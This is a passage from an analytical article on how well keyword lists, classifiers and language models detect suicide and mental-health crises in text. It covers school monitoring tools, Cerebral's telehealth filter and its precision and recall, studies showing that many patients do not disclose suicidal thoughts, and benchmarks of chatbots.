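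2. When it detects a possible sign of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's human reviewers.
3. If the reviewers think the problem might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. When the danger seems imminent it telephones, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

Other products differ, and their makers reveal little about them. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten said they used AI to flag students' activity, six had human reviewers, and 12 monitored students around the clock. "AI" could mean a classifier, a word list or both, as Burt's use of the term shows. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* describes tools that scan students' public posts for certain words and phrases, which is closer to a keyword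 filter.

GoGuardian, another widely used product, seems to react to single words at least some of the time. *Your Kids Are Being Watched* (Jackson, 2026) cites the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as finding that GoGuardian raises more false alarms than accurate ones and that it flagged Bible verses containing the word "naked". A word list would make this mistake, but so could a learned classifier like Twitch's AutoMod.

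### How many alerts are real

Companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from schools' own records. The Associated Press used a public records request to obtain data on more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*).

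This means a precision of just over a third, much better than the 8% of the invented word list at the start. But Gaggle's reviewers normally screen alerts before a school sees them, so the algorithm's own precision was probably lower. The figure also depends on the officials' judgement, and they may have dismissed some students who needed help. The recall is unknown, as it is for most filters.

In Lawrence, one former student said that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Staff also called students from a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures, but copies of the pictures showed that it was a false alarm. The district later adjusted its settings.

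In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school, about one in four students had alerts. Bryan and Lurye don't explain the difference, but arts students may write more stories. Staff called in one student at the school over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

### What happens after an alert

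A false alarm does fairly little harm if it only leads to a conversation with a counsellor. One counsellor in Vancouver even welcomed the chance to meet students she didn't know. Other responses to false alarms are far harsher.

Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl in 2023 after Gaggle picked up a violent, racist joke she had made in a chat with friends. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and she couldn't talk to her parents until the next day. Her mother called the comments wrong and stupid but said the context showed they weren't a threat. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". However, Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, regardless of how Gaggle's interface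 is designed.

The police may also get involved when a student is a danger only to themselves. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of these may have prevented a death, but the figures don't show how many were necessary. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

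Schools often use the software for discipline too. In the 2024 survey, 49% of teachers whose schools used monitoring said a student had got into trouble for something they did online. 18% of LGBTQ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, compared with 10% of other students. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board dropped Gaggle in 2023.

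### Whether monitoring prevents harm

Schools and companies reply that some alerts bring help in time. Officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counsellor who receives three or four alerts a month said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of these cases, and that families often hadn't known about the problem. Lightspeed, a Gaggle competitor, says its software helps understaffed schools notice early warning signs.

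These accounts are credible, and reading millions of students' messages would very likely uncover some real crises. But the accounts don't show how many of those students would have got help anyway, for instance because a friend told a teacher. Bryan and Lurye report that in 2023 RAND, a research institute, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as employing one extra counsellor.

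A single district couldn't determine whether the software prevents suicides, even with careful records. Suppose one student in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. Vancouver, with about 22,000 students, would average roughly two deaths a year, so chance alone could double or halve the number. Among Gaggle's 6 million students, the same rate would mean 600 deaths a year, and a 20% fall would mean 120 fewer. Researchers could look for an effect of that size by comparing many districts that adopted the software at different times. They would need data from the companies or the districts, which have so far mostly been reluctant to share it.

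### Students who know that someone is reading

Some students don't know about the monitoring and write to friends as if in private. Others learn about it and change what they write. The same Vancouver counsellor said that Gaggle worked well for detecting suicide risk, but students "find a workaround" when they realise it is flagging them. In Oklahoma, Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal, including questions about her period, on her school laptop after she found out about Gaggle. Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old at a California high school, told CalMatters (2025) that she avoids her school computer as much as possible, although her complaint was about blocked websites rather than monitoring.

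In a 2021 Center for Democracy & Technology survey, 60% of students said they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas online because they knew someone was monitoring them (THE Journal, *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression*, 2021). This is the best available number for self-censorship, but it can't simply be subtracted from a filter's recall. Students may have been thinking of jokes, politics or complaints about teachers. The survey doesn't show whether a suicidal student would write less or use different words. Students who say they hold back also may not do so consistently.

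If the effect on students in crisis is anywhere near as large, it matters more than most differences between word lists and classifiers. A better classifier may recognize a reworded message on a school laptop, but neither type of filter can scan a message sent from a student's personal phone.

False alarms probably speed this up. When staff question a student about a harmless story, the student and their friends learn that the software exists. If alerts fell at random on 10% of students a year, a student with ten close friends would have a 65% chance of at least one friend setting off an alert. At the arts school's rate of one in four, the chance would be 94%. Real alerts cluster, and not every alert leads to a conversation, so the true figures are lower. Still, enough false alarms can turn students who never thought about the filter into evaders, which weakens both the claim that false alarms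 do little harm and the claim that vulnerable users don't evade filters.

Keeping the monitoring secret wouldn't work for long. In Durham, a teacher who didn't know that the school was testing Gaggle promised a student that an assignment on mental health would be confidential. Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private in the student's work, and a classmate described the student as "blindsided". That experience may well make a student trust the next adult less, and many people already hide suicidal thoughts from doctors and therapists.

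The students whom an alert could harm most have the strongest reason to evade monitoring. LGBTQ students are more likely than their classmates to be depressed or suicidal, and an alert may also reveal their sexuality to their parents. As on Instagram, the people who evade the filter may therefore be at higher risk than those it catches.

Knowing about the monitoring can also lead students to seek help through it. Susan Enfield, a former superintendent near Seattle, described a middle-school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who knew that staff were reading and used Gaggle to reach them. Enfield called it "that student's way of asking for help". A word list would serve such a student well, but so would a button that messages a counsellor, which a school could offer without reading anyone else's writing.

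## A telehealth company's filter for crisis messages

Cerebral, an American company that provides mental-health care online, used a word list to search patients' messages for crises. Patients who message a clinic want somebody to read the message, whereas students on school laptops often don't expect an adult to read what they write, and some stop writing there when they find out. Cerebral's records are therefore the most direct test of a word list on people who aren't trying to evade it. The list caught between 95% and 99% of the crises that staff knew about, but more than nine in ten of the messages it flagged were harmless, and Cerebral needed a classifier to make the results manageable.

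*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that the telehealth company Cerebral used to detect crisis messages from patients. Several of the researchers worked for Cerebral. The company served more than 200,000 patients, who could message their clinicians about anything from an appointment to an emergency. Before the system existed, the average response took over nine hours. The system looked for suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence, and self-injury without suicidal intent.

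### A list, a classifier and a person

The first stage was a list of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness", "feel terrible" and "negative thoughts". The software reduced words to their root forms. The list was much broader than most school or platform lists, which focus on words for suicide. It might well match a message from a patient who said a new drug's side effects made them "feel terrible".

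Messages that matched the list went to a logistic regression, a simple learned classifier that gives each feature of a message a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The features were sequences of one to five words, and a sequence counted for more if it was rare in other messages. "Hurt", "hurt myself" and "never hurt myself" could therefore have different weights, which isn't possible with a list of single words.

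Every ten minutes, a program posted the messages that scored above the threshold to a Slack channel. Crisis specialists read each one, marked the flag as appropriate or inappropriate, and decided what to do. The system never blocked a message, so patients had no block to get around.

The list also determined what the classifier learned. Fewer than 1% of messages were about a crisis, so to save time the researchers labelled only messages that contained a listed term. Even among these, only 17 of 596 chosen at random were crisis messages. To find more, the researchers looked up patients who had reported a crisis to staff and labelled the 606 messages those patients had written in the previous seven days, of which 365 were crisis messages. The final classifier learned from all 1,202 messages, many of them from patients who had been open about being in crisis.

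Cerebral probably kept the list because the classifier had been trained only on messages that contained a listed term. Saving computing power can't have been an important reason once the system was running, because an ordinary computer can run a logistic regression on 100,000 short messages very quickly. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, avoids most of the computation that a large model would otherwise do.

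### How many false alarms a missed crisis is worth

To choose the threshold, the researchers asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many harmless messages they would be willing to read to avoid missing one crisis. After some discussion, the group settled on 20. This gives a simple measure of how badly a filter does:

cost = false alarms + 20 × missed crises

It also gives a rule for single messages. If a message has probability *p* of being a crisis, ignoring it has an expected loss of 20*p*, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Flagging is better when 20*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A specialist should therefore read a message even if the chance that it shows a crisis is only one in 20.

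Swaminathan told Stanford HAI, in *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), that the choice of this cutoff "should be made by the end users", which at Cerebral meant the clinical teams, rather than by the model's builders. The survey didn't include patients, who might have chosen a higher ratio than 20 because they suffer when a crisis is missed, while the company pays for having flagged messages read.

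The group also labeled messages cautiously, counting ambiguous ones such as "I need help" as crises, although Swaminathan pointed out that the patient might need help scheduling an appointment. This probably raises the system's measured precision somewhat, because a flag on such a message counts as correct.

The threshold Cerebral used in practice is unclear. Swaminathan and colleagues report a threshold of 0.01, well below 0.048, but they also report that the median harmless message in the later test scored 0.019. At a threshold of 0.01, the classifier would have flagged more than half of the harmless messages that reached it. It flagged about 3% of them, so the threshold in use was probably higher.

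### One month of messages

In October 2022, 32,803 patients sent 102,471 messages, and staff identified 557 of these (0.54%) as crises. The list passed 9,795 messages to the classifier, which flagged about 780. The table compares this system with three alternatives, using the ratio of 20 to 1.

| Approach | Messages specialists read | Crises found | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | – | 11,140 |
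| List alone | 9,795 | 529 | 5.4% | 9,826 |
| List, then classifier | about 780 | about 516 | 66% | about 1,090 |
| Specialists read everything | 102,471 | 557 | 0.5% | 101,914 |

The list alone was barely better than no filter by the company's own standard, under which flags are worth reading only if more than one in 21 is a real crisis. About one in 18 was. The classifier then removed about 97% of the false alarms and missed only about 13 crises. At two minutes per message, specialists would have needed about 326 hours to read everything the list flagged, but only 26 hours to read what the classifier kept.

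The list also matched at least one message from 6,973 patients, 21% of everyone who wrote that month. Calling an emergency contact after every match, as China's rules for AI companions could require, would have alarmed thousands of families. At Cerebral, a false alarm took a little of a specialist's time, and the patient probably never knew about it.

The time from a patient sending a message to a specialist assessing it fell from an average of nine hours to a daily median of 8 to 13 minutes. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting for the program's next run, since specialists usually responded to a flag within about a minute. The comparison is between an average and a median and has no control group, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Swaminathan and colleagues didn't measure whether faster responses kept patients out of hospital or prevented suicide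 attempts.

Cerebral's filter would have much lower precision on a general chatbot, where crisis messages are rarer. If 0.05% of messages are crisis messages, as OpenAI estimates, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 15%.

### Four missed crises or 28

Swaminathan and colleagues give two different counts of the crises that the list missed. In the text, they report four, and a recall of 99.3%. Their table of message characteristics shows 28 crises among the 92,676 messages that didn't pass the list. Since 529 crises did pass, the list's recall would then be 95%.

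The two versions agree on the total number of crises to within two or three. The 5.67% precision published with the higher recall implies that the list caught about 555 crises instead of 529, so about 25 crises count as caught in one version and missed in the other. The researchers don't explain the difference, but they may have used different versions of the list for the two calculations.

This also affects the recall of the whole system, because a crisis has to get through both stages:

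system recall = list recall × classifier recall

The published recall of 97.5% seems to be the classifier's alone, since it equals 516 of the 529 crises that passed the list. If the list missed four crises, the recall of the list and classifier together was 0.993 × 0.975, or about 97%. If it missed 28, their combined recall was about 93%. The claim that people who aren't trying to evade a filter use the words on its list is well supported either way. But a patient whose crisis went unflagged may have waited hours for a reply, and if the list missed 28, about 41 crisis messages went unflagged in a month instead of 17.

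### "Tired of being alive"

The four messages discussed in the text included the phrases "tired of being alive", "not exist", "not feeling okay" and "ER". These are ordinary ways to describe distress, and nobody would choose them to get past a filter. The people who wrote the list hadn't thought of them.

Adding "tired of being alive" would be an easy and probably lasting fix. The other three terms would cause more false alarms. "Not feeling okay" also describes a cold, "ER" appears whenever someone mentions a past hospital visit, and a patient might complain that an appointment does "not exist" in the app. Reading the flags from the list alone was already barely worthwhile, and a few more terms like these could produce too many false alarms to justify it. The classifier would remove many of the extra false alarms, but only after training on new examples.

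Short messages may be especially easy to miss because they have fewer chances to include one of the list's 275 terms. Messages that contained a listed term had a median length of 170 characters, compared with 83 for the rest.

### Crises that nobody noticed

The recall figures cover only crises that someone at Cerebral recognised. If the system didn't flag a crisis, a support worker had to notice it and pass it to the specialists, who recorded it in a spreadsheet. Swaminathan and colleagues assumed that all other messages were harmless. Company policy required staff to pass on every crisis, so this is a better check than most operators have. But a busy support worker may overlook the same indirect messages that the keyword list misses.

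Even a low rate of unnoticed crises would matter because the list rejected so many messages. If one in 1,000 rejected messages was an unrecognised crisis, the list would have missed about 93 more crises, and its recall would fall from 95% to 81%. Cerebral could have checked this with fairly little effort by having specialists read 3,000 randomly chosen rejected messages. If they had found no crises, Cerebral could have been about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

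The list was also tailored to these patients, because the researchers added terms as they found new crisis messages during labelling. They then tested the system on messages from a later month, which is a fair test of how it worked at Cerebral, but a school that quickly wrote its own list shouldn't expect 95%. One month is also too short to show how quickly the list would have lost recall through drift.

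An earlier test suggests that the classifier had trouble with patients who were close to a crisis. The test used 481 messages from 2021 and 2022, many written in the week before a crisis. The classifier flagged 88% of the messages labelled harmless. In one message with that label, a patient described no longer wanting anything and sensing danger. Many clinicians would probably want to see that message despite its label. Most harmless messages in October were much easier to recognise, such as one thanking staff for arranging a meeting.

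Swaminathan and colleagues checked patients aged 18 to 21 separately, in case younger people's slang caused problems. The classifier's recall for this group was 98%, about the same as for everyone else. This result is reassuring, but it is based on only about 40 crises. A 19-year-old may also write more formally to a clinician than to a friend, and Cerebral's figures don't include younger teenagers.

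### When the message is about something else

A filter can find a crisis only if the patient writes about it. *Building a Natural Language Processing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Suicide-Related Events* (Bhandarkar, Arya and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of 420 messages from Mayo Clinic patients to their own clinicians. Within 30 days of sending the messages in the first set, the patients died by suicide, attempted it, or went to hospital for depression or suicidal thoughts. No such event followed the messages in the second set.

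"Suicide" or a related word appeared in 15 of the first 420 messages and in none of the comparison messages. A filter for those words would have had a recall of under 4%, with no false alarms in this sample. A longer list would have found more, since these patients also mentioned depression and asked for help more often. But even the researchers' best model, which used 550 word roots along with punctuation and emotional tone, had a recall of only 56% and flagged 31% of the comparison messages.

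These results don't contradict Cerebral's, because Cerebral's staff judged whether a message showed a crisis, while the Mayo researchers looked at whether the sender had one within a month. Someone may ask about a prescription and become suicidal two weeks later, or already be suicidal and not mention it. A keyword list can therefore catch 95% of crisis messages and still miss most of the people who will soon be in crisis, including those who deny suicidal thoughts when a doctor asks.

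Word lists can still find patients whom a questionnaire misses. Fierce Healthcare's *AI in action* describes a study by NeuroFlow, which makes mental-health software for clinics. NeuroFlow searched patients' journal entries for a list of suicide-related terms and studied 425 people the list had flagged. About 58% might otherwise have gone unnoticed, because they either hadn't reported suicidal thoughts on their latest depression questionnaire or hadn't filled it in. Since the study included only flagged patients, it doesn't measure how many at-risk patients the list missed.

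### Posts written for friends

Word lists are harder to use on messages people write to each other than on messages they write to a clinic. In *Online suicide prevention through optimised text classification*, Desmet and Hoste (2017) studied Dutch-language posts from Netlog, a social network popular with teenagers. They rejected keyword searches because people misspell words, use "suicide" in phrases such as "political suicide", and often refer to suicide indirectly, as in "Wouldn't it be better if I went now?"

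Desmet and Hoste trained a classifier instead, and it had much the same weakness. In tests on the training data, it found over 90% of the posts about suicide. Among about 10,000 new posts, it found 36 of the 58 about suicide, or 62%, with one false alarm. The posts it missed didn't mention suicide explicitly. A version trained to find only posts that showed a serious risk found 11 of 26.

The training data probably explains much of this. Nearly all its posts about suicide had been flagged by someone or found by Desmet and Hoste's partners in searches for "suicide" and its Dutch equivalents. A classifier trained on these would learn to rely on explicit words, as AutoMod may have done with slurs. The new posts also included a larger share of serious cases, and Desmet and Hoste note that serious posts tend to refer to distress less directly. The percentages are rough because there were only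 58 posts, but they suggest that a word list on a teenage forum would miss some of the people at greatest risk, even if none of them were trying to avoid detection.

Facebook had more trouble with false alarms. Card (2018), a Facebook product director, explains in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that people constantly use "kill", "die" and "goodbye" in posts that aren't about suicide, such as "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". Facebook's classifier at first flagged so many harmless posts that reviewers couldn't use it.

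The team improved the classifier by choosing better examples of harmless posts. They used posts that users had reported as possibly suicidal but trained reviewers had judged harmless. These were full of jokes and exaggeration, so the classifier could learn to distinguish such language from serious posts, which it could not learn from random posts about holidays and lunch. The classifier also used the time of day and friends' comments. Comments like "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the most serious posts, and "I'm here for you" under less urgent ones. Comments could also help when a post contains no worrying words, because a friend may still recognise a crisis.

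Card gives no figures for recall or precision, and Facebook added a note in 2021 that the article might be outdated. But the homework example helps explain why Cerebral's results may not carry over to social media. Patients have little reason to joke about killing themselves when messaging their psychiatrist. The same 275 terms would probably have much lower precision on teenagers' public posts, where such jokes are common and real crises are rarer.

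### Crisis lines and newer models

People who contact a crisis line are even more clearly seeking help than Cerebral's patients, but their conversations are harder to sort because nearly everyone is upset. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling encounters* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) compared a logistic regression much like Cerebral's with a neural network that takes context into account, using 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis service in the western United States. The logistic regression found 40% of the conversations that counsellors had rated as higher risk, and the neural network found 62%.

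Much of this gap may come from the thresholds. The two models ranked conversations almost equally well. The logistic regression gave a higher-risk conversation a higher score than a lower-risk one 88% of the time, and the neural network did so 90% of the time. But the logistic regression flagged fewer conversations, and 76% of its flags were correct, compared with 60% for the neural network. With a lower threshold, the logistic regression would have caught more serious cases. Cerebral's simple model had high recall partly because the company had decided that a missed crisis was as bad as 20 false alarms.

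Counsellors' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Four reviewers reread the 32 higher-risk conversations that the neural network had missed and decided that 15 were lower risk. Many clients had calmed down by the end of the conversation.

Thomas, Lucht and colleagues found a larger difference between models in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (2025). They used 1,348 chats from krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to 25. One model represented each word by a fixed set of numbers, while the other, a transformer, adjusted those numbers to the surrounding words. The transformer misclassified 1% of suicidal conversations as non-suicidal, compared with 17% for the fixed-word model. It also found 72% of the most serious cases, in which the person had considered a method, made plans or gone further, compared with 28%.

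This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of using context. The researchers put less work into the fixed-word model, and neither model's input included the word sequences that Cerebral's model used. They also left out very short conversations and balanced the test so that each category was equally common, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. They warn that even the transformer needs new examples to keep up with changes in young people's language.

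Since 2023, researchers have increasingly tested general-purpose language models for this work. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk assessment* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's ratings of 16 risk factors in krisenchat conversations with those of four experts. It cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 identified 62% of patients with suicide plans and clinicians 53%, though GPT-4's precision was lower, at 60% compared with 70%. The telehealth company Brightside Health has also compared GPT-4 with clinicians at predicting crises from what new patients write, in *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction Among Telemental Health Patients* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024).

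Companies have also been moving toward machine learning. Talkspace, an online therapy company, has used a trained classifier since 2019 to alert therapists to worrying messages. By late 2023 it had flagged 32,000 members, according to Fierce Healthcare. NeuroFlow used a word list in its journal study but later tested GPT models on 125 artificial journal entries, as Holley, Daly and colleagues' *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (2025) reports. Sword Health, which built a classifier for conversations with chatbots, says that keyword systems miss indirect signs of danger and that too many alerts discourage people from opening up.

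Newer models can recognize a phrase like "tired of being alive" without anyone adding it to a list, but most published tests use artificial or specially selected messages. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter from the health company Verily found 99% of crises in 1,800 simulated messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones. If crises were as rare as they were in Cerebral's messages, those error rates would give a precision of about 40%, lower than the 66% Cerebral achieved with a word list and a logistic regression. The two sets of messages are too different to show which filter is better. A fair comparison would require running both filters on the same month of real messages and having specialists read a random sample of those that neither flagged.

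*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026) finds that language models are good at detecting suicidal thoughts in text but are still unreliable without human oversight when someone's safety depends on the assessment. Cerebral's specialists already provided that oversight in 2022. They had time because the classifier sent them about 25 messages a day instead of the 316 from the keyword list.

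## What people in distress leave unsaid

Cerebral's word list worked well on patients who wrote about being in crisis. But many suicidal people don't say they are suicidal, even when a clinician asks, so a filter can miss them no matter which words are on its list.

### What patients tell clinicians

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. The table treats an expressed suicidal thought as a flag and a later suicide as the event the flag should predict.

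| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former psychiatric patients | 46% | 19% | 3.9% |
| Other settings, such as general practice, prisons and the military | 22% | 4% | 0.3% |
| All | 41% | 14% | 1.7% |

Precision is low mainly because suicide is rare, and low precision doesn't mean the flags were wrong. Someone who reports suicidal thoughts and lives for decades still needed help when they reported them.

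The recall means that about 59% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment. The studies often followed people for years, and McHugh and colleagues think that in many of these cases the thoughts began closer to the death, so not all of these people were hiding something. Recall ranged from 0% to 97% across studies. It was higher in studies where more people reported suicidal thoughts, which may explain much of the gap between psychiatric patients and everyone else.

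*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites an older study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. That figure probably overstates how often suicidal people deny having such thoughts, because patients who admitted them may have received help and survived.

*Shame and Self-Stigma Among Suicidal Patients* (Knapp, 2023) describes a survey by Blanchard and Farber, which found that 31% of therapy patients had misled their therapists about suicidal thoughts at least once and 21% had done so consistently.

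### Why patients keep quiet

In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts to explain why. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy. Their main fear was being sent to hospital against their will, which they thought could happen if they admitted even mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment came second. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospital were reduced or controlled. Blanchard and Farber suspect that some clients overestimate this threat, but those clients have just as strong a reason to keep quiet.

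*Non-disclosing youth* surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental-health professional. According to Life in Mind's summary, 39% had never told their clinician about the thoughts, most commonly because they doubted the clinician would keep the information confidential. Others expected the thoughts to pass, or felt that they interfered with life less than their other problems did.

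These people were hiding their distress from a clinician, a hospital or their parents, and few were thinking about software. Many would have hidden it just as carefully if there were no filters.

### A ceiling on every filter that reads text

If a filter looks for expressions of distress, the share of people in crisis whom it finds is

share found = share who write about their distress × share of those people whom the filter catches.

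Suppose that 41% of people in crisis write about it, a figure borrowed from clinical screening. A word list that catches 95% of those people would find 39% of everyone in crisis, and a perfect classifier would find 41%. If 60% wrote about it, the same word list would find 57%. Nobody knows the true share for any chatbot or clinic, and it may be far from 41%, but where most people stay silent, improving the filter helps little.

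A classifier can exceed this limit only by guessing from other things a person writes, such as complaints about sleep or medication. The best model in the Mayo Clinic study did something like this and produced many false alarms as a result.

How much a filter can detect also depends on what the operator does with flagged messages. The clients in Blanchard and Farber's study kept quiet because of what they expected to happen next. If a chatbot becomes known for alerting the police or relatives, some users will probably stop telling it things, as some pupils do under school monitoring.

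### Whether people tell software more

Some people seem more willing to tell a machine. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which nearly 60% of the people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi, whom the article interviews, said "the problem is us" if patients admit something on paper and deny it in person. He blames the way clinicians ask.

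The 60% probably overstates the advantage of software. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within a day, so some people may have answered truthfully both times. The figure also leaves out anyone who said no to the app and yes on the telephone. Clinicians interviewed for *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* described similar cases, in which military clients denied suicidal thoughts on screening questionnaires and then told a therapist several sessions later, once they trusted the therapist.

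A chatbot is available at night, costs little and doesn't look worried. Ajmani and Nguyen (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected 53 first-person accounts of turning to AI in a mental-health crisis. People turned to it because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. In a survey of young people reported by AJMC (2026), 63.3% of those who used chatbots for mental-health advice had told nobody about it. Respondents who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to use a chatbot, so the users aren't only people without access to care.

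OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, this would be 1.35 million people a week. Many people therefore do tell a chatbot. The estimate can't be used to work out what share of suicidal users they make up, because it leaves out anyone who gave no sign.

None of this is a fair comparison between software and people. A better study would randomly assign patients to answer the same questions from a chatbot or a clinician, and would tell half of each group that an alarming answer might lead to a call to their family. If patients in that half told the chatbot no more than they told the clinician, people were probably telling chatbots more because nothing happened afterwards.

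### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents knew about her anxiety and poor sleep, and that she had used the word "depression" by Thanksgiving. But her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know how bad things were. Months after Rottenberg's death, the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had set up as a therapist called Harry.

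She hid her distress from the people around her but not from ChatGPT. Even a perfect classifier might have found nothing in her messages to her therapist, while a simple word list might have found a lot in her chats. ChatGPT evidently recognised some of the danger, because it recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Recognising a crisis was therefore not enough, as the case of Adam Raine also suggests.

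Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. A therapist who replied to Reiley's essay on the website Speaking of Suicide (2025) pointed out that people kept suicidal thoughts secret long before AI. Without ChatGPT, Rottenberg might have told nobody, or the relief of telling the chatbot might have removed the pressure to tell someone who could have come to the house. One case can't settle this, but it does show that an operator may hold the only record of a crisis. An alert could have reached people who wanted to help, but if Rottenberg had expected one, she might not have written those pages.

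### Distress without an alarming word

Other people only hint at their distress. They may describe feeling detached from ordinary pleasures, or mention a loss and then ask a question that would be harmless from anyone else. Researchers have built several tests from such messages.

For *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,308 texts that implied suicidal thoughts. They drew on psychological research into how suicidal people associate themselves with death and generalise from a single failure. They replaced explicit references to death with ordinary images, added a setting such as a factory closure, and kept a text only if two annotators agreed that it still contained suicidal thoughts. A word list would presumably miss most of these texts, because they were designed to avoid direct statements.

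Eight language models then replied to the texts, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for Llama 3.1 70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model could detect the hint and still fail, because a reply also failed if it offered only general reassurance or didn't encourage the person to seek support elsewhere. Despite the paper's title, these figures therefore don't measure how often the models detected the danger.

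A second round supports this reading. Li and colleagues told the models that the person had been expressing existential concerns and asked them to respond carefully. Harmful replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, but suitable replies also became rarer for six of them. If the models' only problem had been missing the hint, the warning should have helped more. The test also had no harmless texts, so it would not have penalized a model that treated every sad message as a suicide risk.

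All eight models are now old. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 more recent ones in 125 configurations. Each held conversations of up to 20 turns with 200 simulated patients, whose problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Forty of the patients weren't at risk, and some of the others disclosed their risk only indirectly or gradually. Combined scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

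Configurations averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, which means asking how immediate it is, what is making it worse and what protects the person. Exploration scores ranged from 22 to 93. Weaker models often sounded supportive without asking the questions a clinician would need answered, which matters most for people who only hint at their distress.

K-Bench can't show how closely its simulated patients' hints resemble those of real people at risk. Vowels and colleagues compared the patients' language with 50 conversations between real users and an AI called Amanda, but none of those users were at risk. The study also doesn't report a separate score for patients who disclosed indirectly. The design of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) could produce one because it gives each simulated user a level of suicide risk and a level of openness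 about it. Comparing users with the same risk but different openness would show how much indirectness alone reduces a chatbot's recall.

Language models get worse at detecting suicidal thoughts as a conversation grows longer. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted 400 statements, with or without suicidal thoughts, at different points in therapy transcripts and artificial conversations. Eight clinicians had an average F1 score of 0.86 whether or not 200 turns came first. The models' scores fell with length, although eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. Repeating the instructions reversed most of this decline in therapy conversations. The best models are good at this task, but a test on single messages will overstate how well they do in long conversations.

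Chatbots sometimes underestimate an emergency that lacks an obvious sign, even when they have all the facts. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how soon 15 chatbots would recommend care for people described in psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. In these cases, they often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly but justified a slower response by citing the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence. Word lists make a similar mistake much more often.

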